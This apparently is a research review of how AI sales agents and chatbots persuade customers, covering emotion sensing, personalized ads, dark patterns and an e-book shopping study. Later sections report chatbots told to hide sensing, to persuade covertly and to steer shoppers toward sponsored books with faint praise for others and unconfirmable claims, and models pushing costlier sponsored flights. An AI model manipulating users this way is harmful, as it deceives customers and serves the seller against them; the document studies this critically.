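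The models did much better when people talked about something that mattered to them. On the monologues that a language model had rated most significant to the speaker, the best score for good or bad feelings was 0.8. On the least significant ones, scores were near zero. If this holds for sales calls, software will detect a customer's feelings much more accurately when she talks about losing her job than when she talks about television channels. It would then be most accurate when she has the most at stake, although a human listener could easily tell that she was unhappy without it.

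Written chats have the same problem. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, collected 2,148 customer-service chats in which people unknowingly wrote to a human posing as an automated agent. Customers and outside readers often described the customers' emotions differently, agreeing most on gratitude, anger and neutral messages. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) warns that models trained on outsiders' labels can pass such errors on to systems that use those models.

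A seller could reply that it cares about what customers will do, regardless of what they feel. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *MSMT-FN*, trained a program on 877 real marketing calls in Mandarin. They point out that a customer can say "Thank you so much, that's very kind" while firmly refusing, so a friendly tone is a poor sign of interest. When the program sorted calls into three levels of interest, it matched experienced salespeople's labels 64 percent of the time. Those labels are the salespeople's opinions about who would buy, which could be wrong.

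Manzoor and colleagues used a stricter test in their study of when to end a sales call, comparing predictions with actual outcomes. Their data covered 11,627 calls, of which 5.5 percent ended in a sale. Their model needed only transcripts, so a seller may not have to detect emotions to predict how a call will end.

### The "Sensed but Not Told" experiment

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that acting on bodily signals can change people's minds. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each chose four topics they had opinions on, such as AI ethics or the cost of living, and discussed them in separate conversations with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot always argued the opposite side.

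In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, and the person's resting averages. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the figures nor these instructions. Before the third conversation, the researchers told participants about the sensing, which they had unknowingly experienced in one of their first two conversations.

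While the sensing was hidden, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. Participants also rated their agreement with each opinion before and after the conversation. They moved at least one point toward the chatbot's position in 53 percent of conversations with sensing (25 of 47) and 26 percent of those without it (12 of 46). These percentages include conversations held after the sensing was disclosed and exclude three in which the participant started with a neutral opinion.

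The study had only 24 participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in persuasiveness runs from 0.66 to 2.17 points. Even with sensing, the average rating was below the middle of the scale. The participants came from university channels, and the study measured their opinions only immediately after each conversation. They also didn't have to spend money to change their answer to a question about social media, as a customer does when agreeing to a larger cable package.

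After the disclosure, the gap in persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, which is small enough to be chance. This doesn't establish that telling people about the sensing protected them. Everyone was told halfway through, so they might have rated the later conversations differently because they were tired or had grown used to the chatbot. There was also no clear drop in how far their opinions moved toward the chatbot's after the disclosure.

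The most important limit is that turning sensing on gave the chatbot both data about the person and instructions to think about the person's state and adjust its tone. Those instructions might have made it more persuasive even without useful data. With sensing on, 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent with sensing off. Perhaps participants simply found a more assertive chatbot more convincing.

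Before the main experiment, Wei and colleagues had tested the data and the instruction separately. Four researchers read sample replies and judged whether the chatbot had adapted to the person's emotions:

| | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| With bodily signals | 251 of 252 judgments (99.6%) | 7 of 252 (2.8%) |
| Without bodily signals | 38 of 252 (15.1%) | 18 of 252 (7.1%) |

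The instruction alone rarely produced replies that looked adapted, so it is less likely to explain the whole result. But the judges assessed only whether the replies looked adapted, not whether they suited the person or changed anyone's mind. A chatbot given another person's heart rate might have produced equally confident replies and persuaded people just as well.

An experiment on customer service has a similar weakness. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 friends and relatives to take an imaginary computer problem to a chatbot. One version adjusted its tone to the emotion in their messages, and the other had instructions to stay stoic. Participants rated their trust in the adaptive version at 4.1 out of 5 and in the stoic one at 3.1, but the adaptive version was no better at solving their problems. They may have preferred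 a friendly chatbot whether or not it read their emotions correctly. A seller could benefit from that extra trust even if the chatbot's advice were no better.

Emotional replies do not always improve a customer's mood. In the chats that Labat and colleagues collected, customers were often annoyed or still wanted something after a human operator apologized or expressed empathy. This could be because operators apologized mostly to customers who were already upset. To find out whether the apologies themselves failed to help, operators would have to apologize at random.

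### No public field test of emotion-guided selling

No public field experiment appears to have tested whether reading customers' emotions during calls or chats increases sales. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them, and unsupported advertising claims such as Cogito's are not a substitute for published results.

The closest evidence comes from larger trials of AI sales agents. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested his company's agent on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. The websites randomly assigned visitors to the company's agent, an agent based on a general-purpose model, or no AI agent. Revenue per visitor was 10 percent higher with the company's agent than with no agent. Among visitors who used the chat, the conversion rate was 21.6 percent higher, in relative terms, with the company's agent than with the general-purpose agent.

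Both agents had the same interface, product data and instructions, so the difference suggests that what an AI says in a sales chat can matter a great deal. The company had trained its model on 4.6 million commercial conversations, including some in which buyers hesitated or objected. The model may have learned to respond to hesitation, but it may also have learned to recommend better products. The trial compared whole models, so it cannot show how much of the gain, if any, came from reading the customer's state.

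*One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026) reports a 14-day test of AI sales calls in a campaign that reached 3.1 million people. Among customers selected partly by propensity score, the new system's immediate sales rate was 33 percent higher, in relative terms, than an older system's. But the older system followed a fixed script, so almost any system that could answer unexpected questions might have done better.

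### How a wrong reading can harm a customer

Suppose the cable customer pauses to look for her last bill. The software classifies her as undecided, and the worker makes another offer that she has to refuse. If software mistakes her polite refusal for interest, the company may keep calling her. These errors do the company little harm, since another attempt takes a minute and sometimes produces a sale, so it has less reason to correct them than the customer would like.

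Mistakes can also affect who gets a better deal. If a company offered a discount for every one-word reply that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged as frustrated, 77 of every 100 discounts would go to replies that were not frustrated, and 16 of the 39 frustrated replies would get no discount. Some upset customers would therefore pay more than calm ones because of how they sounded.

Some groups are likely to suffer more of these errors than others. EPIC, a US privacy organization that wants to ban emotion recognition everywhere, cites evidence in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) that systems link Black people's faces to negative emotions more often than white people's, even when their expressions are identical. It also warns of low accuracy for disabled and elderly people. On a sales call, someone who stutters or is speaking a second language may pause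 more often. Software that treats pauses as indecision would direct more persuasion at that person.

A software-generated label can be hard to challenge once people treat it as fact. Wong and colleagues cite a study of patent applications for workplace emotion recognition, many of which present the software's output as a person's true inner state. A customer who does not know that the software has labeled her "aggressive" cannot correct the label. Behavioral Signals, which sells voice analysis, recommends deciding in advance when not to act on a prediction. That would prevent some bad decisions, but it would not address EPIC's further objection that collecting such intimate data invades privacy even when the readings are accurate.

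### An experiment that would settle the question

A company could test emotion-guided selling by randomly assigning customers to four versions of the same AI sales agent on the phone. Every version would have the words of the conversation and the same products and prices to offer. They would differ only in their instructions and voice data:

| Version | Instruction to infer the customer's state | Voice data |
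|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | None |
| Instruction only | Yes | None |
| Borrowed data | Yes | From another customer at a similar point in a call |
| Real data | Yes | From the customer on the line |

The most informative comparison is between real and borrowed data. If the version with real data sells more, the agent is getting useful information from the customer's voice. If both sell equally well and beat the plain version, the gain comes from a change in the agent's style, and the sensors add nothing. Neither result would prove that the agent had identified an emotion. To test that, the company could ask a random sample of customers right after the call how they had felt during it, and compare their answers with the agent's inferences.

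If 5.5 percent of calls normally end in a sale, as in Manzoor and colleagues' data, detecting a rise to 6.5 percent would take about 8,800 customers in each group, or roughly 35,000 in total. That is far more than 24 people, but a company that makes millions of sales calls could easily include that many. In the EU, the company would have to tell customers about the emotion analysis, so the experiment could not measure the effect of analyzing their emotions without their knowledge. Where the law allowed it, an ethics board could approve a version that also randomized when customers learned of the analysis, with a full explanation for everyone afterward.

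As in any test of tailored pitches, the company would also need to track later cancellations and complaints, especially among customers in financial difficulty. That would take a larger sample. If real data raised sales without raising cancellations or complaints, the software might be helping people find packages they wanted rather than helping the company sell to them at weak moments.

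## How much does fitting the message to the person add?

As the Thumbtack simulation showed, a fair test of a tailored message compares it with the best message the company could send to everyone. Suppose 5 percent of customers buy without hearing from the company, 8 percent buy after its best general message, and 8.5 percent buy after a tailored one. The tailored message raises the purchase rate by 3.5 percentage points, but only half a point of that comes from the tailoring. Many experiments compare a tailored message with no message, or with one written for the opposite kind of person, and both comparisons can make tailoring look more valuable than it is.

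### Personality ads on Facebook

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field tests of psychological targeting, three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers target users by their "Likes", the pages and topics those users had endorsed, but not by personality. The researchers therefore used a database that linked millions of users' Likes to their personality test scores to pick out Likes typical of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", and of introverts, such as "Stargate".

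In the first campaign, a British beauty retailer advertised to women in both groups. Some women in each group saw ads written for extraverts, and others saw ads for introverts. The ads reached 3.1 million users and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw ads written for their own group were about 1.5 times as likely to buy as women who saw the other ads. The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people high or low in *openness*, a preference for the new over the familiar. Users were 1.3 times as likely to install the app after a matching ad as after a mismatched one.

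Those ratios compare the right ad with the wrong one. The published counts also show roughly what would have happened if everyone had seen the same ad, assuming that the two audiences were equally large:

| Who sees which ad | Beauty purchases per million people | App installs per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Each group sees its matching ad | 151 | 72 |
| Everyone sees the better single ad | 136 | 75 |
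| Everyone sees the worse single ad | 113 | 45 |
| Each group sees the other group's ad | 98 | 48 |

Matching the ad to the person's personality produced 11 percent more beauty purchases than showing every woman the ad for introverts. It produced slightly fewer app installs than showing everyone the ad for people low in openness, because people high in openness installed the app about as often after either ad.

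Even the 11 percent is uncertain. It comes entirely from the extraverts, who made 144 purchases per million after their own ad and 114 after the introverts' ad. With so few purchases, that difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The table also slightly overstates how well a single ad would do, because the better ad was chosen after the results were in. But neither ad was meant for a general audience, and a good general ad might have beaten both.

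The third campaign tested two ads for a puzzle game on people who liked similar games and were, on average, introverted. The company's usual ad promised "intense action", and the new one offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The new ad led to 3.7 installs per thousand people, compared with 3.2 for the usual one. The campaign had only one audience, so the new ad may have done better partly because it appealed to more people of every type. Matz and colleagues argue that general appeal does not explain the whole difference.

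### How Facebook's delivery system clouds the results

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook's delivery system, rather than random assignment, determined who saw which ad. Within the audience an advertiser chooses, the system tends to show each ad to the people most likely to respond to it.

Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, call this problem "divergent delivery". In their example, a landscaping company tests an ad about sustainability against an ad about beautiful gardens. The platform may show the first to people who enjoy outdoor activities and the second to people interested in home decor. If the first ad sells more, the company cannot tell whether the ad was better or reached people who were already more likely to buy.

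Something similar could have happened in the beauty campaign. The system might have shown the extraverts' ad to the extraverted women who go out often and buy a lot of makeup. That ad would then have sold more even if its wording persuaded nobody.

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers behind the Facebook campaigns agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that they were unlikely to explain these results. The pattern of sales partly supports this. A system that found better customers for one of the ads would have raised that ad's sales in both groups. To produce the actual results, it would have needed a more specific bias, favoring a different ad in each group. That is possible, because the platform looks for the best recipients of each ad separately.

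How much this matters depends on how the result is used. Braun and Schwartz advise companies to keep using platform tests to predict which ad will do best on the same platform with the same settings. A beauty retailer that plans to stay on Facebook can therefore use the 11 percent as a rough forecast, but a lawmaker can't use it to determine whether fitting an ad's words to a personality changes what people buy.

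### A weekend in Rome, advertised by ChatGPT

In the Facebook campaigns, people had to write an ad for each personality type, but a language model can write one for each customer. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested such messages in four studies with 1,788 people in total.

Most of these studies did not use a general message. In one, people compared an iPhone ad written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" with one for someone "reserved and quiet", and extraverts tended to prefer the first. Across all four studies, 20 of the 33 effects tested were statistically significant. That is good evidence that ChatGPT can write for a personality type, but weaker evidence of how much tailoring adds in practice, because a company would rarely consider sending extraverts an ad written for introverts.

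The fourth study did include general ads. Earlier surveys had measured the personalities of its 297 participants. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad for a weekend in Rome that suited the trait on which they were furthest from average. A very disorganized person, for example, might read about sleeping in and ignoring schedules. People who saw a personalized ad first were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a general ad first, on a scale that went up to $2,000. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both ads, the difference was $58. For Nike sneakers, personalization added about $5 on a scale up to $150, which could easily be chance.

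The 95 percent confidence interval for the $117 runs from almost nothing to about twice that amount, and nobody had to pay for a trip. The general ads were also a weak comparison. ChatGPT wrote five of them from a one-line request, and each participant saw one at random, whereas a company would test all five and use the best. The personalized ads that Matz and colleagues print as examples are also longer than the general one, so some of the gain may come from the extra detail.

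Telling people about the tailoring made little difference to its effect. In one of the iPhone studies, researchers told some of the 471 participants that an AI had written the ads, and told others that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither notice measurably weakened people's preference for ads that suited them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result for political ads matched to openness. People may like an ad that suits them whether or not they know why it suits them.

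### Debating GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a larger benefit in conversation. They assigned 900 people to short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly chosen side against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the researchers gave the opponent the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

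People who debated GPT-4 when it had personal details about them had 81 percent higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without such details. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 percent, which could be chance. The details therefore raised GPT-4's odds of success by about 48 percent (1.81 divided by 1.22). Human debaters who received the same details did no better than those who did not.

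This is the best evidence that a profile can help in a conversation, but it is fragile. Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and the difference between the versions was barely statistically significant (P = 0.04). The format was also unusual because GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to be selective. Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference in style between the two versions and suspect that the one with the profile picked issues that mattered more to its opponent. With more room, the version without it could have raised several issues, perhaps including the same ones.

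### Experiments in which profiles added little

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used a much larger sample of 8,587 Americans, whom they asked for personal details such as age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a 200-word argument on one of four political issues. It tailored some arguments to the reader's own details and others to false details, and wrote the rest without any details. A control group read nothing.

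The untailored arguments raised support for the position by 6.2 points on average, the tailored ones by 4.8, and those based on false details by 3.1. The gap between the tailored and untailored arguments could be due to chance. But on two issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, tailoring made the arguments significantly less persuasive. Giving GPT-4 nine details about a person instead of one did not make its arguments more persuasive.

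Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument may depend more on the issue than on the reader. GPT-4 may also misjudge what particular groups believe, or it may write to a stereotype, as if all Democrats of a certain age thought alike. If the second or third explanation is right, better models could tailor messages more effectively. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they never concluded that personalization cannot work.

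Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, then tested conversations on a far larger scale. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. The simplest gave the model the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and the others trained models on this kind of information plus demographic and political details.

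They measured opinions on a 100-point scale, and the gains from other changes put personalization in perspective:

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Personalizing the conversation | 0.4 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 points |
| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | 2.3 points |
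| Holding a conversation instead of showing a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 points |

Personalization probably has a real effect, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 0.6 points, but no method of personalizing added more than one point. The gain from picking replies was also smaller, about 0.6 points, for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively.

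The 0.4 points measure only the value of having a profile. Conversation's 2.9-point advantage may come partly from the model adapting to what the person writes, which requires no profile, although conversations also take longer and contain more information. The experiment is good evidence that a profile adds little to a conversation, but it does not show that an AI sales agent gains little by adapting to what a customer says.

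*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people received texts on ten political issues, and GPT-4's personalized texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. But every AI-written text in that study was personalized, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of personalization.

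### Comparisons with human writers

Some studies of personalized messages test whether AI writes better than people, not how much personalization adds. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had 400 people judge ads tailored to openness or neuroticism. Participants chose the AI's ads 51 percent of the time and human experts' ads 49 percent, effectively a tie. In a second study, 800 people judged ads built on broad appeals, such as an expert's endorsement or a product's popularity, and chose the AI's ads 59 percent of the time.

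The AI did better with broad appeals, but the two studies used different ads and neither compared a tailored ad with a general one, so the results don't show that broad appeals work better than tailored ones. They do suggest that a company could improve its advertising with AI without collecting data on its customers' personalities.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI and human persuaders differed in effectiveness by only 0.02 standard deviations, though results varied widely between studies. Only one of the seven, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, personalized the AI's messages, and none measured purchases. The meta-analysis included only studies that compared AI with humans, which excluded experiments comparing tailored AI messages with untailored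 ones. It therefore provides almost no evidence on the value of tailoring.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. People often rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds or spending money. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people rated real political ads from Facebook as more persuasive when the ads suited their level of openness, but the ratings do not show whether anyone's opinion changed. Wei and colleagues describe studies of chatbots that asked for charitable donations. Changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy, but did not consistently affect what they gave.

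Simulated customers can be misleading too. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which simulations of users predicted that personalized chatbots would lead people to act in more environmentally friendly ways. Real people who used the personalized chatbots showed no significant change compared with those who used non-personalized ones. A company that tested its sales pitches only on simulated customers could likewise overestimate the effect of personalization.

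Tailoring also seems to help more when the general message is weak. It helped when the alternative was a Rome ad written from a one-line request or a debater limited to a sentence or two. It helped little or not at all when the alternative was a 200-word argument from a model told to act as a persuasion expert, or a long conversation full of facts. These experiments differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. A plausible explanation is that a strong general message already contains many of the points a tailored one would use.

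Tailoring depends on an accurate profile. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, GPT-4's arguments for NATO raised support by 5.6 points when the model had the reader's true details and by 1.0 point when it had false ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Messages written for the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than general messages. Correctly personalized messages raised more than general ones in only one of the studies, where the human writers addressed their own demographic group.

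A company can work out how accurate its profiles need to be for tailoring to raise sales. If a correct profile adds one percentage point to the purchase rate and an incorrect one subtracts two, more than two-thirds of the profiles must be correct. Most of these experiments used details that participants had supplied themselves. A seller that guesses personality from browsing will make more mistakes, but it may also know what a customer bought last month, which could be more useful than personality.

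### What a one-point gain is worth

Suppose a seller contacts a million people and earns $60 on each sale. If tailoring the message raises the purchase rate from 5 to 6 percent, the seller makes 10,000 more sales and earns an extra $600,000. If tailoring costs 10 cents per person, the seller keeps $500,000 of that, and would break even if tailoring raised the purchase rate by only 0.17 percentage points.

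But one point is a very large gain in most advertising. In the beauty campaign, the better single ad led to 136 purchases per million people, or about 0.014 percent. Matching raised this by 15 purchases, worth $900 at the same profit per sale. The value of a gain therefore depends heavily on how often people buy in the first place:

| Gain from tailoring | Extra sales per million people | Extra profit before costs |
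|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 6 percent | 10,000 | $600,000 |
| 11 percent more sales, starting from 5 percent | 5,500 | $330,000 |
| 11 percent more sales, starting from 0.014 percent | 15 | $900 |

The 0.4 points in the political experiments do not belong in this table because they measure movement on an opinion scale, and nobody knows how many purchases such a movement would produce. A slightly more favorable opinion of a larger cable package might be enough to persuade a customer who was almost ready to buy it, but other customers may still not buy.

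### From political opinions to purchases

Tailoring may work better in selling than in politics. In the political experiments, the model had to defend a fixed position, and a good argument for NATO may work on almost everyone. A trip to Rome has more features to choose from, such as nightlife for one person and museums for another. Matz and colleagues suggest this as one reason their Rome ads did better than their sneaker ads. A seller can also change the product it recommends, which these experiments did not do. Showing a hiker boots in her size probably matters more than describing them in words that suit her personality.

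Other differences make the experiments a poor guide to real sales. Researchers paid participants to take part, while customers can close the page. Most of the experiments also used models released between 2022 and early 2025, which are much weaker than those available now. Newer models may write both tailored and general messages better, so the gap between the two could grow or shrink.

Persuasion also fades, which matters less to a seller than to a political campaign. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people retained only about 40 percent of the immediate change in their opinions a month after talking to GPT-4o. A campaign can lose a voter whose opinion drifts back before the election, but a customer who subscribes during the conversation keeps paying after her enthusiasm fades, unless she cancels.

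The finding about facts and evidence probably applies to selling too, since buyers also need information. But telling a model to rely on information carries a legal risk, because it can make the model less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave a 2025 version of GPT-4o this instruction, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive, because telling another model to make things up did not increase its effect. A company could therefore try to remove false claims without losing sales, and deception law gives it a reason to do so.

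These results support the third view's claim that profiles add little on average, at least in political persuasion, but not the broader claim that AI persuasion is weak. A rule that only restricted the use of personal data would still let an AI sales agent use the methods that increased persuasion most in these experiments.

### A fair test of tailored selling

A company could answer much of this question with an experiment on its own customers. It would first test many general messages on one group and keep the one that sold best. It would then randomly assign new customers to receive that message, one tailored to their own profile, one tailored to another customer's profile, or no message. The product and price would stay the same. The company would send the messages by email so that no advertising platform chose the recipients, and its results would include everyone it had assigned, even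 people who never opened the email.

Using borrowed profiles would test whether any gain came from the customer's own data, as the borrowed voice data would in the proposed test of emotion-guided selling. The company would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 5.5 percent.

The same experiment could be run with an AI sales agent, adding a comparison between two groups of customers. One group would talk to an agent that had no profile of them but could respond freely, and the other to an agent that gave everyone the same prepared answers. The difference between the groups would show how much a seller gains by adapting during the conversation, which the experiments on profiles have barely examined.

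## How far do interfaces and AI shopping assistants steer choices, and does disclosure help?

A seller that controls the screen or the conversation can influence a customer without knowing anything about her. Experiments that show everyone in a group the same screens give an idea of how large this influence is.

### Sign-up screens that make refusing harder

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered American adults a data protection and identity theft plan during a survey. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, in which the accept button carried the word "recommended" and, to refuse, people had to click through to another screen and choose an option that described refusing as not wanting to protect their data. A third group saw an aggressive version that also made people sit through warnings about identity theft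 before they could refuse.

Strahilevitz later presented the results to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022):

| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, if people who quit the survey count as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

People were randomly assigned to a design, so the differences between the rows measure uplift. Based on the last column, more than half of the people who accepted under the mild design would have refused a plain offer, as would about 70 percent of those who accepted under the aggressive design.

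The two columns also imply that roughly one person in eight quit when shown the aggressive design. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that this design provoked a strong backlash, while the mild one did not. A company that wants its customers to come back therefore has good reason to choose the mild design, which still more than doubled sign-ups.

Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild design than well-educated people, even though everyone in the group saw the same screens. A design can therefore influence some customers more than others even if the company collects no data about them.

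Survey participants only had to click to accept, so the acceptance rates may not apply to a checkout page where people enter card details. The differences between the designs are more informative than the rates.

In a field experiment by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), participants installed a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie-consent screens they saw while browsing. They accepted all cookies more than half the time even without a dark pattern. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, and purely visual changes had smaller effects. These results are preliminary, and accepting cookies has no visible consequence for the user. But the findings fit the FTC's case over Amazon Prime, which also depended on how much harder it was to refuse or leave than to join.

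### Choosing an e-book with a chatbot

A chatbot can also argue for a product. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. In the study, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books chose one from a catalog of 5,495 popular titles, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive the book they chose.

Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a shopping assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro or one of two Chinese models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each time an assistant searched the catalog, it got five books, and the software randomly chose one to be "sponsored". On the search page, two in every ten books were sponsored. Because sponsorship was random, the sponsored books suited shoppers no better on average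 than the others, and about 20 percent of people would have chosen one if the promotion had no effect.

There were five versions of the shop:

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
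| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers measured detection by asking participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, toward which books. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

Placement had little effect in the first two rows. The chatbot figure was clearly above 20 percent, so putting a book first had some effect, but the 4.4-point gap between the chatbot and the search page could easily be due to chance. Shopping by conversation did not in itself make people much easier to steer.

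Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book by another 34.4 percentage points, so about one in three chose a sponsored book because of what the chatbot wrote. The five models did not differ significantly, so a retailer could probably get a similar result from any of them.

The instructions told the models that participants had agreed to be deceived, which may have made them more likely to comply. A model might refuse if a shop openly asked it to mislead real customers. But models seem to comply with milder requests too. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models in which the operator nudged the assistant toward sponsored products. Most models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

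### Faint praise for the other books

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots had described the books. They compared how often each technique appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and of the others in the same conversation. When the chatbots were free to persuade openly, the largest differences were these:

| Technique | More common for |
|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | Sponsored books, by 96 points |
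| Connecting the book to what the shopper had said she liked | Sponsored books, by 65 points |
| Caveats and warnings | Other books, by 55 points |
| Plausible praise that the catalog could not confirm | Sponsored books, by 43 points |
| Flat, minimal descriptions | Other books, by 42 points |

Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. A shopper who asked for a thriller might have read an enthusiastic paragraph about why one sponsored book was perfect for her, then one line about each of four others.

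Caveats and flat descriptions were more strongly associated with shoppers choosing a sponsored book than any other technique, ahead of connecting the book to the shopper's tastes. The association may not be causal, because the chatbots selected the techniques and may have used more of them on shoppers who already seemed interested. Emotional language was not associated with success, but the chatbots used it for nearly every sponsored book, so there were very few cases without it for comparison.

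If the pattern is causal, it creates a problem for deception law, because demonstrably false praise was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. A shop that hides payment for a recommendation may well be deceiving its customers. But once it labels the recommendation as paid, little in these conversations would be plainly false, and it is hard to argue that a chatbot misleads customers by being unenthusiastic about four books.

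The result also differs from the political experiments, in which telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive. In the bookshop, the language about sponsored books was slightly less analytical than that about other books. Evidence may matter less when people are choosing a novel.

### What the "Sponsored" label changed

In the labeled version, participants read a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and every sponsored book carried a label. The chatbot was also instructed to disclose the sponsorship whenever it mentioned one of these books. This is more disclosure than many shoppers get now. Even so, 55.5 percent of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent without the disclosure.

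The difference of 5.7 points is not statistically significant. The confidence interval, adjusted for the study's many comparisons, runs from a reduction of about 15 points to an increase of about 4, so the experiment does not prove that labels are useless. Salvi and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5.7-point drop would need nearly 1,200 people in each group, three times as many as they had. They also ran the labeled version a few weeks after the unlabeled one, as part of a second study, which makes this comparison a little weaker than the others.

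Even at the most favorable end of that interval, disclosure would reduce the share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book by 15 points, to 46 percent. That is still far above the 26.8 percent who chose one when the chatbot didn't try to persuade them.

The chatbots persuaded in almost the same way whether or not the books were labeled as sponsored. The main change was that, with labels, they sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. A label on a web page is fixed, but a chatbot can explain the label to the customer in a way that favors the seller.

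Even with labels marking the books on the screen, only 40 percent of participants reported noticing any bias. Some probably overlooked the labels. Others may have seen them and answered no, since a person can reasonably think that an openly labeled advertisement is not "bias". The 35.1 percent in the table is therefore a poor estimate of how many people saw the labels.

Among participants who reported bias, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were usually right about the direction of the bias, scoring 80 percent without labels and 87 percent with them. On the search page, 12 percent of people reported bias, but they scored 24 percent, not much better than picking books at random. Most of them seem to have been suspicious by nature.

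### The price of hiding the sales pitch

The last version of the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without arousing suspicion. It steered 40.7 percent of them, compared with 61.2 percent for the open version, and detection accuracy fell from 17.9 to 9.5 percent.

The models became subtler mainly by treating the other books more fairly. The gap between sponsored and other books in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the models connected sponsored books to the shopper's tastes much less often. Differences in technique and wording account for nearly all of the drop in persuasion, which suggests that much of what makes a pitch effective also makes it noticeable.

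A shop that expected no complaints would prefer the open chatbot, which steered more people, most of whom didn't notice. A shop worried about its reputation might accept the weaker effect of the chatbot that hid its influence better. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would presumably object more to the second shop because of this concealment, even though its chatbot changed fewer choices. The concealment would matter less to Klenk, since both chatbots chose their words for their effect on sales.

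### Were the persuaded shoppers worse off?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take one dollar. The researchers then told them what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

| Version | Kept the book | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot, placement only | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 37.6% | 32.4% |
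| Persuasion with labels | 38.8% | 33.8% |
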